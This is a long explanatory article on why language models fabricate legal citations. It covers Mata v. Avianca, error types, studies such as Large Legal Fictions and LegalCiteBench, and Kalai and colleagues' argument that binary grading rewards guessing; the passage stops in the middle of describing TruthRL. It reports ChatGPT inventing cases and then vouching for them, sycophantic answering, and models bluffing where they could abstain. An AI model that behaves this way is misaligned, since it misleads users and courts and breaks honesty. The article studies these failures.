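# Why language models invent legal citations: guessing, sycophancy and the absence of shame or accountability

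## Invented cases in court and the explanations offered for them

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are programs that learn from a very large collection of text to continue a passage one word or piece of a word at a time. When people ask chatbots for legal authority, meaning the statutes and earlier court decisions that support an argument, the answers sometimes include decisions that no court ever gave. Researchers use the word hallucination for a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. A fabricated citation refers to a case or law that does not exist, or gives a name and reference number that do not match. A misrepresented authority is a real case or law cited for something it does not say. Both matter in court because American judges decide cases largely by following earlier decisions, and the rules of procedure make whoever signs a filing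 responsible for the law in it.

### Mata v. Avianca

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit in the federal court in Manhattan. Roberto Mata said that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. In January 2023 the airline asked the court to dismiss the suit as too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel that gives passengers two years to sue. Mata's lawyers argued that Avianca's bankruptcy had stopped the two-year clock, because a bankruptcy filing automatically halts lawsuits against the debtor.

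Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for the research. The judge later went through the chat history in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). Schwartz began by telling the chatbot to argue that the bankruptcy had paused the time limit. ChatGPT produced general remarks about the treaty, wrote that the answer depended on the country, and then wrote that a bankruptcy does pause the limit, without citing a case. Schwartz asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, then for "more cases". Each time, ChatGPT supplied what he had asked for, in summaries and excerpts. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the resulting document under penalty of perjury and filed it on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had read it for style but looked up none of the cases.

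Avianca's lawyers did look them up. Two weeks later they told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and that the few they had found did not support the points at issue. Castel's own search also failed. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce nine of the decisions, and LoDuca filed copies or excerpts of eight. The texts alone were enough to raise suspicion. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines* begins as a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then becomes Anish Varghese's complaint that an airline kept him off an overbooked flight. The opinion places his bankruptcy under two different chapters of the bankruptcy code and breaks off without a conclusion. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, cites itself as precedent.

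On May 25 Schwartz admitted that the cases came from ChatGPT, which had described them as real when he asked. Six of the decisions were invented. On June 22 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he gave much weight to the fact that they stood by the cases after Avianca and the court questioned them. He imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge named as the author of an invented opinion. In a separate ruling that day, he rejected the argument the invented cases had supported, held that nothing can pause the treaty's time limit, and dismissed the suit.

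### Why a false citation looks real

The *Varghese* decision carried the citation 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019). This is called a reporter citation, after the reporters, the printed series that publish court opinions. Here 925 is the volume, "F.3d" is the third series of the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of the federal appeals courts, and 1339 is the page on which the decision starts. The parentheses give the court, in this case the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, and the year.

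Every part of this citation is plausible. Volume 925 contains decisions from 2019 and has a page 1339, which falls within *J.D. v. Azar*, a decision of a different appeals court that starts on page 1291. The invented opinion's docket number was also real, but it belonged to an unrelated case against the U.S. Attorney General. Of the three judges listed on the opinion, two sat on the Eleventh Circuit and one on the Fifth.

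A reader can't detect the mismatch from the citation alone. A credit card number ends in a check digit calculated from the other digits, so most made-up numbers fail a simple arithmetic test, but reporter citations have no such check. Castel's order has a genuine citation, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, and a reader who sees it beside the false one has to open the volume or a database to tell which is which.

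### Five kinds of error

Looking up a citation can show that a case like *Varghese* doesn't exist, but it misses other errors. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted the errors they found discussed in American court cases into five kinds.

| Kind of error | What is wrong | Example from the courts |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | No such case exists | *Sims v. Souily-Lefave* (Nevada, 2025): a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)" |
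| Mismatched name | The name and the reference belong to different cases | *Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive* (Pennsylvania, 2025): an attorney cited *Tinch v. Video Indus. Servs.* with a database number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob* |
| Wrong page | The case is right, but the page cited does not support the point | *SASC v. School Supply Connection* (Ohio, 2024): an attorney gave no page at all |
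| Misquotation | The quoted words do not appear in the case | *Harris v. Take-Two Interactive* (Colorado, 2025): a plaintiff quoted words on courts' power to punish bad faith that are not in *Chambers v. NASCO* |
| Misrepresented content | The case does not support the point | *Jakes v. Youngblood* (Pennsylvania, 2025): an attorney cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about defamation claims that the decision does not contain |

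The Ohio case fits its row only loosely, because the attorney left out the page number and the court warned that it would disregard citations without one. Liu and colleagues constructed an example that fits the definition more closely, in which a reference to page 514 of a decision becomes page 511.

The invented *Varghese* opinion contains several of these errors. It cites *Holliday v. Atlantic Capital Corp.*, which does not exist. It cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, a real Supreme Court decision at 516 U.S. 217, as an appeals court decision at 516 F.3d 1237. It cites *In re BDC 56 LLC* as 330 B.R. 466, when the decision is at 330 F.3d 111. Both citations have the right volume number but the wrong series and page. The opinion also attributes a quotation about the Montreal Convention to a Supreme Court decision that does not contain it, and cites *In re Rimstat* on the effect of bankruptcy,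 although that decision concerns penalties for lawyers' misconduct.

A clerk with a database can catch the first two kinds of error in the table in minutes. Misrepresented content takes longer to catch because someone has to read and understand the decision. The filing in *Mata* also misrepresented real authorities. Castel found that only one of those it cited fully supported the point for which the lawyers had used it, and that one more did so in part.

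### What the count of court cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started a public database of such cases in the spring of 2025. It held 2,334 of them by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) used a slightly earlier version with 2,203 court matters, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, or about 42 percent, someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it does not support.

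The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that the problem "shows no sign of abating". The quarterly figures have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth, which was not yet over. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he does not think there are many cases, all things considered.

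He may be right about the models, but the count cannot establish it. A case reaches the database only if someone used AI to prepare a filing, the model made an error, nobody removed the error before filing, and a court then noticed it and wrote about it. Roughly:

recorded cases = AI-assisted filings × share containing an error × share of those left uncorrected × share of those that a court detects and discusses

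Only the second term on the right, the error rate, describes the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people file 100,000 AI-assisted documents, 10 percent contain an error, half of those errors go uncorrected, and courts discuss a fifth of the uncorrected ones. The database gains 1,000 cases. If use then doubles and the model's error rate halves, the database gains another 1,000, so the count doesn't show that the model improved.

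The other terms do change. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 percent of summer associates, the law students who work at firms over the summer, said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Most cases in the database involve people who represent themselves. Liu and colleagues point out that they lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that a chatbot can invent a case, so fewer of their errors are likely to be caught before filing. Detection varies with the kind of error. When Liu and colleagues planted wrong page references in legal briefs, GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, caught only 52.8 percent of them. Detection also varies by country. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information there is easier to get.

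The rules for entry add some noise. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, and many entries list the tool only as "implied". He makes an exception for some judicial decisions where AI use is only alleged, such as a Scottish employment tribunal's judgment with two false quotations, which the tribunal corrected while denying that AI had produced them. People can also invent citations unaided, and Liu and colleagues mention a made-up one in a federal case from 2009. The data also lag because courts rule well after the filing, almost four months later in *Mata*, and the counts for the most recent quarters may still grow as Charlotin finds more decisions.

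Calculating an error rate requires a known number of attempts. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models and checked all of the more than 8,000 citations produced. They found no consistent decline in the error rate across generations. This seems hard to reconcile with Charlotin's explanation, although the newest model they tested dates from late 2025, before his figures fell.

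### How developers make a chatbot

The explanations for invented cases involve different stages of building a chatbot, the first of which is pretraining. The developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and runs text from a very large collection through it. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The training program then computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is zero if the network was certain of that token and grows as *p* approaches zero. The program adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. After trillions of tokens the network can continue almost any kind of text, including legal briefs. The penalty measures how well the network predicts text in the collection, and no step checks whether a statement is true.

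Given a question, a pretrained model may continue with three more questions, as on a page of exam problems. Post-training is further training that teaches it to answer instead. Developers usually begin with examples of good conversations. They then let the model write its own answers, score them, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. At this stage a model can also learn to abstain, which means answering "I don't know" or "no such authority" when it has nothing reliable to offer. How well it learns this depends on the examples and on how the scoring treats such answers.

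Preference training is a form of post-training based on human judgments. Raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers often fit a second model, the reward model, to these choices. It scores each answer, and the difference between two scores predicts how likely raters are to prefer one answer to the other. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. A rater who does not look up 925 F.3d 1339, however, sees a confident, well-formed answer to a hard question and may well prefer it to an honest answer that offers no case.

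When a chatbot with retrieval answers a question, a search program fetches documents from a database or the web and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write its answer. A model without retrieval works closed-book, using only what it learned in training. ChatGPT worked this way when Schwartz consulted it in early 2023, although he took it for a "super search engine". Even with retrieval, the search can return the wrong decision, or the model can misstate the right one. Legal research tools that use retrieval hallucinate at rates of 17 to 33 percent, according to a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

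### Five explanations and what each predicts

The simplest explanation is statistical guessing. Pretraining exposes a model to the general form of a reporter citation an enormous number of times, but to any one citation perhaps only a handful of times. The model therefore reproduces the form reliably and fills in probable names and numbers. If this is right, models should usually be correct about famous cases and much less often about obscure ones, even when the person asking has no stake in the answer.

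Guessing of this kind does not explain why a chatbot fails to say that it knows of no case. Kalai and colleagues, whose argument Demir summarizes, hold that errors persist because training and evaluation reward guesses. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10 percent chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. A model that does not know the answer therefore still does better by guessing. If they are right, a model trained under a rule that subtracts points for wrong answers should abstain more and invent less, even if it knows no more law than before.

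Schwartz asked for cases on his client's side and received them, which suggests sycophancy. Sycophancy means changing an assessment to fit what the user believes or wants when that should not affect it. Preference training could produce this habit if raters tend to like answers that agree with them. If two people ask a sycophantic model the same legal question but make clear that they hope for opposite answers, they should get opposite conclusions, each supported by invented cases. *Mata* cannot test this, because a model with no tendency to please would also have had to invent cases for Schwartz's side to meet his request.

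Some people think chatbots invent cases freely because they feel no shame. A lawyer tempted to make up a case can imagine the judge asking for a copy, and the thought of the embarrassment may be enough to stop them. If the absence of shame is the main cause, invention should remain about as common when developers change only the scoring rule or add a legal database, since neither change makes the model feel shame. A more modest version of this view, which treats shame as one restraint among several, is easier to believe but harder to test.

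The last explanation is that the model lacks accountability, meaning it does not have to answer to anyone who can penalize it for a false statement. Castel could penalize two lawyers and their firm, but not ChatGPT. If this explanation is right, invented citations should be less common wherever a person or company has to answer for them and faces a penalty. Accountability is easy to confuse with rewarded guessing, because subtracting points in training also penalizes wrong answers. But subtracting points changes what the model writes, even if nobody ever has to answer for the result. A fine acts on lawyers instead, and could keep invented cases out of court by making them check citations, even if the model kept inventing cases at the same rate.

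## How a model writes a citation to a case that does not exist

A language model writes a citation the way it writes everything else, one token at a time. The software picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Without retrieval, the software doesn't check a list of court decisions during this process.

*Strickland v. Washington*, 466 U.S. 668 (1984), is a Supreme Court decision on the right to a competent defense lawyer. So many documents cite it that after "Strickland v. Washington, 466 U.S." a model will probably give 668 almost all the probability. For an obscure case, the probability spreads over hundreds of numbers that would all look right. The software still picks one, and the resulting citation looks no different to the reader.

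### One citation, piece by piece

Some parts of the citation *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, 925 F.3d 1339 (11th Cir. 2019), follow patterns that a model can learn from other citations. Other parts are arbitrary, and a model can get them right only by memorizing them.

| Piece | What patterns supply | What only memory can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Party names | A passenger against an airline, since the question concerns air travel | Whether these two parties ever met in court |
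| Volume (925) | A number that fits the period | Which of that year's volumes |
| Reporter (F.3d) | The right series for a federal appeals decision of 2019 | Almost nothing |
| Page (1339) | A number of one to four digits | The exact page |
| Court (11th Cir.) | One of 13 federal appeals courts | Which one |
| Year (2019) | A year that fits the volume | Almost nothing |

Publishers number the volumes of a reporter in sequence, so the volume number rises with the year. Volume 925 of F.3d contains decisions from 2019 and volume 950 decisions from 2020, and by 2022 the fourth series, F.4th, had reached volume 40. Once ChatGPT had written "925 F.3d", 2019 was the obvious year to put at the end. The page number can't be inferred from the volume or year in this way. If a year of appeals decisions fills 35 volumes of 1,000 pages each, a model that has the right year for a real case but guesses the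 volume and page would be right about once in 35,000 tries.

The other invented cases in *Mata* follow the patterns too. *Miller v. United Airlines* has the citation 174 F.3d 366 (2d Cir. 1999), and volume 174 dates from 1999. For *Martinez v. Delta Airlines*, a supposed Texas decision, ChatGPT gave a Westlaw database number beginning with 2019 and a date in September 2019.

Academic references have a similar mix of parts, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) measured how well a model recalls each one. Niimi asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1, without search, for five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and told it to leave a field empty if unsure. Niimi then checked the 100 references by hand. Fifteen were correct, 68 described a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper. GPT-4.1 recalled titles and first authors most easily. It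 needed far more exposure to a paper to get the journal, volume and pages right, and it was unreliable on the year throughout. The year should be easier in legal citations, because the volume number nearly determines it.

Accuracy also rose with a paper's citation count. It began to climb at around 90 citations and leveled off near 1,200, beyond which GPT-4.1 reproduced references almost word for word. Citation count is only a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data, and this result covers one model in one field. Still, the parts of a reference became reliable in roughly the order one would expect if the model memorizes what it sees often and guesses the rest. Some of the guesses combined details from real works. In a separate example, GPT-4.1 invented a marketing paper by taking its authors, title and journal from different publications.

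### Why learning to predict text leads to errors

More or better training may not stop a model from inventing cases. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that for some kinds of fact, pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares writing a true statement with a simpler task, called Is-It-Valid. All plausible statements of some kind, such as well-formed citations, fall into either a set *V* of valid ones or a set *E* of errors. A classifier must label each item in a mixture as valid or not. Half of the items come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid, and half are picked at random from *E*. The classifier's misclassification rate, err_iiv, is the share of items it gets wrong.

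Any language model can do this job, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model makes an error when it writes a statement of this kind. The ratio |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny for citations because there are far more wrong ones than right ones. δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that consists of statements above the threshold and the share of real text that consists of those same statements.

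The bound follows from the two ways the classifier can fail. If it accepts a false citation, the model gives that citation more than the threshold probability, so it will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true one, the model gives that citation too little probability, and since probabilities add up to one, the missing probability must go to other statements. When δ is small, the model produces low-probability statements about as often as real text does. The true statements among them can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of its output, so most of the rest must be false. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of failure applies to only half of the test items. If a model could do no better than chance at telling true citations from false ones, err_iiv would be 0.5 and nearly every citation it wrote would be wrong.

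The argument depends on δ being small, and pretraining tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling that probability down or up would lower the penalty for bad predictions, and training makes such adjustments. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match real frequencies. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain, it rains about 30 percent of the time. The bound needs only a weak form of calibration, at a single threshold. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly and its δ would be large.

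A model that produced a whole citation at once would face the same bound as one that writes a token at a time, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for the next token. The proof therefore doesn't depend on models writing one token at a time without being able to go back, which people often blame for invented citations. Writing this way may still add errors in practice.

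### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns that recur in many words, but no such pattern lets it work out one person's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

To study such facts, they set up a simplified world in which each question has a list of possible answers and chance picks the right one, independently of every other question. The training text sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes "I don't know", but never a wrong answer. If the answer to a question never appears in training, the model has no basis for choosing among the possible answers.

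Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample has missed by counting the items that appear in it exactly once. If 20 out of 100 randomly picked citations are to cases that appear only once in the sample, there is roughly a 20 percent chance that the next citation will be to a case not yet in the sample. Kalai and colleagues call the corresponding figure for training data the singleton rate, sr. It is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once, divided by *N*, the total number of training examples.

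Their Theorem 2 says that, for any training method, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

err ≥ sr − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

In this formula:

- err is the probability of a wrong answer when questions come up as often as they did in training.
- sr is the singleton rate.
- *m* is the number of possible wrong answers, taken for the question that has the fewest.
- *N* is the number of training examples and ln *N* its natural logarithm. The term containing them allows for luck in which examples the model happened to see, and shrinks as *N* grows.
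- δ is the calibration gap, now measured over questions and answers together.

The 99 percent refers to the chance involved in picking the right answers and the training examples.

Suppose that a training collection contains 100 million mentions of court cases with their citations, and that 20 million of these are the only mention of their case. The singleton rate is 0.2. Suppose also that each case has a million possible wrong references, about as many as a thousand volumes of a thousand pages would allow. The second term is then 2/1,000,000, or 0.000002. For the third, ln *N* is about 18.4, so the numerator is about 145.5. The square root of *N* is 10,000, which makes the term about 0.0146. The result is

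err ≥ 0.2 − 0.000002 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.185 − δ

A perfectly calibrated model would therefore give a wrong reference at least 18.5 percent of the time, and a model with a δ of 0.03 would do so at least 15.5 percent of the time. The second half of the theorem shows that the bound can't be raised much, because with these numbers some training method produces a perfectly calibrated model that is wrong at most 20.1 percent of the time.

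The example can only illustrate the theorem, because the theorem assumes that right answers are random and independent, while real citations are partly patterned. A 2019 decision would not be in volume 174, for instance. Even if such patterns cut the number of possible wrong references from a million to 35,000, the second term would still be only about 0.00006. The singleton rate matters far more, and it is unknown for court decisions.

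### Whether the theory fits case law

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved an earlier version of the theorem and doubted that it explained invented references. Authors want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites tends to appear on a CV, a university page and several indexes. If most references appear more than once, the singleton rate is low and there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them.

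This objection is strong for some court decisions and weak for others. Thousands of later opinions cite a leading Supreme Court case, but a routine trial court ruling may appear in only a few places, and developers also try to remove duplicates from their training data. Singletons could therefore explain errors about very obscure rulings, but not a wrong page number for a case that dozens of courts have cited.

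Kalai and Vempala suggest that limited capacity may explain errors about references that appear more than once. A network stores many other things in the same adjustable numbers, so it may not retain a reference mentioned only a few times. The general bound still applies in this case, because it holds whatever the reason a model cannot tell true from false. Kalai and colleagues illustrate it with the trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the two before it. Such a model cannot tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind", because the "she" or "he" that determines the answer comes before those two words. If both endings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. Niimi's results also suggest limited capacity or incomplete learning. Papers with several hundred citations must appear in the training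 data many times, yet GPT-4.1 still got details of them wrong.

A request can also have no true answer. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a text that begins by promising to name "The 15 Elves of San Salami". No continuation can be factual, and documents rarely stop there to admit that the writer doesn't know. Schwartz's repeated requests for more cases on his side may have come close to having no true answer. In the briefs that a model learns from, a sentence that introduces supporting authority nearly always continues with a citation.

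Kalai and colleagues say these errors are inevitable only for base models, the models that pretraining produces before any post-training. One could easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and having it respond "I don't know" to everything else. The bound would not force errors on this system because its δ would be large. Post-training can also increase a chatbot's δ. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training and less so afterwards. The chatbot that Schwartz used had been through post-training, so the theorem can explain how its tendency to invent cases began but not why it persisted. Kalai and colleagues say it persisted because of exam-style scoring.

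### How models from 2023 did on federal cases

If models guess what they have not memorized, they should do better on cases that many documents mention. *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic test of this in law. It used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2, all from 2023, so its error rates are out of date, but the way the errors varied is still informative.

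They drew 5,000 decisions from each of the three levels of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts, and the district courts, where trials take place. They balanced the samples by year and, below the Supreme Court, by place. They then wrote 14 kinds of question in three groups:

- The easiest group asked whether a case exists, which court decided it, what its citation is and who wrote the opinion.
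- The middle group asked whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, for a quotation, for an authority the opinion cites, and for the year in which a later court overruled it.
- The hardest group asked about the facts, the procedural history before and after the decision, the central legal question, the holding (the rule the court laid down), and whether two decisions agree.

"Large Legal Fictions" checked models' answers against existing records for nine of its 14 types of legal question. For the other five, it asked each model the same question twice and used GPT-4 to look for contradictions between the answers. This method gives only a minimum hallucination rate, because two consistent answers can both be wrong. On the questions with checkable answers, GPT-4 hallucinated 58 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 69 percent, PaLM 2 72 percent and Llama 2 88 percent.

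Comparing results on two of the easy questions nearly separates a model's use of patterns from its memory. When Dahl and colleagues asked which court had decided a case, they included its citation. A reference to the U.S. Reports identifies the court, because only Supreme Court decisions appear there. The Federal Reporter leaves 13 possible courts, and the Federal Supplement, which covers the district courts, leaves 94. When they asked for the citation itself, they gave the models only the name of the case. The table gives the share of wrong answers when the prompt also contained a few worked examples.

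| Question and model | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court? GPT-4 | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Which court? GPT-3.5 | 0% | 64% | 87% |
| What citation? GPT-4 | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What citation? GPT-3.5 | 64% | 92% | 94% |

Both models made no errors when the citation determined the court, but were wrong about two times in three when they had to produce a Supreme Court case's citation from its name. GPT-4 unexpectedly made fewer citation errors for the lower courts. This may be because it declined to answer more often when the case was obscure, and the table leaves out those responses. Without worked examples, its error rates were 62, 73 and 61 percent, with no steady trend. Across all the checkable questions, every model did best on the Supreme Court and worst on the district courts.

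A case's prominence also mattered within the Supreme Court. Dahl and colleagues ranked the Court's decisions by PageRank, which gives a high score to cases cited by many other much-cited cases. For every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile. The models also did best on decisions from 1953 to 1969, when Earl Warren was chief justice, and worst on the oldest and newest ones. Recent decisions have had little time to be cited, and very old ones may have dropped out of use.

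Among the appeals courts, error rates were lowest for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbors, and also low for the circuits that include New York and Pennsylvania. They were generally higher for circuits in the middle of the country, and highest for the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers usually consider the most influential. This suggests that a court's reputation is a poor guide to how well a model has learned its decisions, though the evidence is weak because the circuits differed by only a few percentage points.

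The wrong answers followed patterns. When asked who wrote a Supreme Court opinion, Llama 2 named Joseph Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name John McLean. Both were nineteenth-century justices. A model would guess this way if it had learned which names often appear as the author of an opinion but not which name belongs to which case.

All this fits the guessing account but does not prove that frequency is the cause. Prominent cases also differ from obscure ones in that textbooks and newspapers explain them in many different words. Dahl and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they could not count how often each case appeared in it.

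Newer models have memorized a good deal of case law. Demir gave models from 2026 only the citation of a case and asked them to pick its holding from five candidates, for 406 citations. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74 percent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, and 20 percent for random choice. The models may have inferred some answers from the case names, because "United States v." at the start of a citation often means a criminal case. Recognizing the right holding in a list is also easier than writing a volume and page number from memory.

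### Asking for precedents from memory

Dahl and colleagues asked about a given case, whereas a lawyer usually starts with a client's problem and looks for cases. Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026), in *LegalCiteBench*, tested how models handle the lawyer's task without retrieval. They used language models to turn 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade into short questions from an imaginary lawyer. In one, the lawyer represents a passenger in a car that was searched without a warrant after a traffic stop in New Jersey, and wants precedents to challenge the search.

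In the retrieval task, a model had to list the authorities that the original opinion cited. The completion task gave it two to four of them and asked for the rest. Each task had 4,899 questions. Chen and colleagues scored the answers with a measure called F1, which combines precision, the share of the model's citations that are on the court's list, with recall, the share of the court's list that the model found:

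F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If an opinion cites 12 cases and a model names five, one of which is among the 12, precision is 0.2, recall is about 0.083, and the score is about 12 out of 100.

The 21 models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5-mini, o4-mini and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3.1. Anyone can download the other 14, which included Llama models with one billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and SaulLM-54B, which its developers trained on legal text. All 21 date from before 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, averaging 6.80 on retrieval and 6.35 on completion. On retrieval, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 3.82, an 8-billion-parameter version scored 1.47, and SaulLM-54B scored 3.77.

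Chen and colleagues also calculated a misleading-answer rate across these two tasks and a third, in which a model had to name the case behind an anonymous summary of facts. The rate is the share of answers scoring 40 or less out of 100 that named at least one specific case or citation. It was above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models and 89 percent for the other, GPT-5-mini.

This figure counts a real and relevant decision as misleading if the original court did not cite it, so it is not the share of answers with invented cases. Human reviewers looked at a sample of the citations that were not on the courts' lists and separated invented cases from garbled references to real cases, real but irrelevant cases, and real cases that might have helped. Chen and colleagues used this review as a qualitative check and did not calculate a rate of invention from it.

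The instructions also pushed the models toward an answer by telling each one to act as a legal research expert and list the relevant authorities directly. The high rates show that models told to name cases nearly always do so, even when they can't match the court's list, but they are weaker evidence of how many of those cases were imaginary. The small gains from larger models also don't settle whether capacity is the problem, because reproducing one court's selection takes more than a good memory for citations. Chen and colleagues believe the gains do settle it, and they blame a lack of grounding and calibration rather than capacity.

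The results are different for statutes. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test of Thai law, had 33 models cite statutes from memory and counted citations to laws or sections that do not exist. The 13 proprietary models invented almost none. Among the smaller open models, Qwen3-8B invented 19 percent of the sections it cited. Across all 33 models, about four-fifths of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited a nonexistent section of a real law.

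This fits the guessing account, because a country has far fewer statutes than court decisions, and legal documents cite the main ones constantly. The test is also easier to pass with a statute than with a case. If a code has sections numbered from 1 to 1,000, any number in that range is a real section, even if it has nothing to do with the question, while a random volume and page number will almost never match the case name given with them.

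## Why the model guesses instead of saying it does not know

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a citation instead of making one up, but the chatbots of 2023 had learned this poorly. When Dahl and colleagues asked four of them whether a case was real, without giving worked examples, none ever declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of guessing on the way developers score their models.

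### Scoring that never favors "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues define binary grading as giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. They show (Observation 1) that abstaining is never a model's best response under binary grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. This is because some response must be worth a point, so at least one response has an expected score above zero, while an abstention always scores zero.

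This proof assumes that a correct answer exists, but some of Schwartz's requests may not have had one. When there is no correct answer, an invented case and a refusal to answer both score zero, so binary grading favors neither. A model that has learned to answer every other question will probably answer these too.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". The nine include GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (questions written by experts). The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades answers on a scale from 1 to 10. Even its grading guide may rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains some invented facts. In four of the ten benchmarks, a language model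 does at least some of the grading and may mark a bluff as correct.

On nearly all these tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an equally knowledgeable one that admits when it is unsure. A separate test for hallucinations would give the second model the higher score, but Kalai and colleagues doubt that a few such tests can outweigh all the others. They contrast this with chatbots' habit of opening answers with "Certainly", which one test is enough to discourage because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests.

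Observation 1 describes the best way to take a test, but a test score does not change a model by itself. Binary grading can cause invented cases only if developers choose training methods because they raise these scores, or use the same kind of scoring as a reward during training. Both are plausible, since developers advertise their benchmark results, but the proof cannot show that either happens.

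### Confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues do not want to replace the existing benchmarks. They propose adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if its confidence is above some target *t*. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, but a wrong answer now costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model has a probability *p* of being correct, its expected score for answering is

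*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table gives the expected score for answering at four targets. Abstaining scores zero at all of them.

| Target *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model is 30% sure | Model is 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (binary grading) | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −6.0 | −1.0 |

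The paper's text gives the penalty at *t* = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its confidence was above 67 percent.

The SAT, an American college admission test, used to penalize wrong answers, as have several national exams in India. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating a confidence target in the question. If a test does not state its penalty, a model that guesses freely does best when the penalty is small and a cautious one when it is large, so developers will argue about which penalty is fair. If the question states the target, the best strategy is always to answer only when confidence exceeds it. Ideally the penalty would match the harm that a wrong answer does, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the task and the user.

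### Training models under different scoring rules

An experiment on training can supply the step that the proof leaves open. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, on factual questions. Their method has the model answer each question several times, scores the answers, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. They compared two scoring rules:

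- The binary rule gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, including "I don't know".
- The three-way rule gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer.

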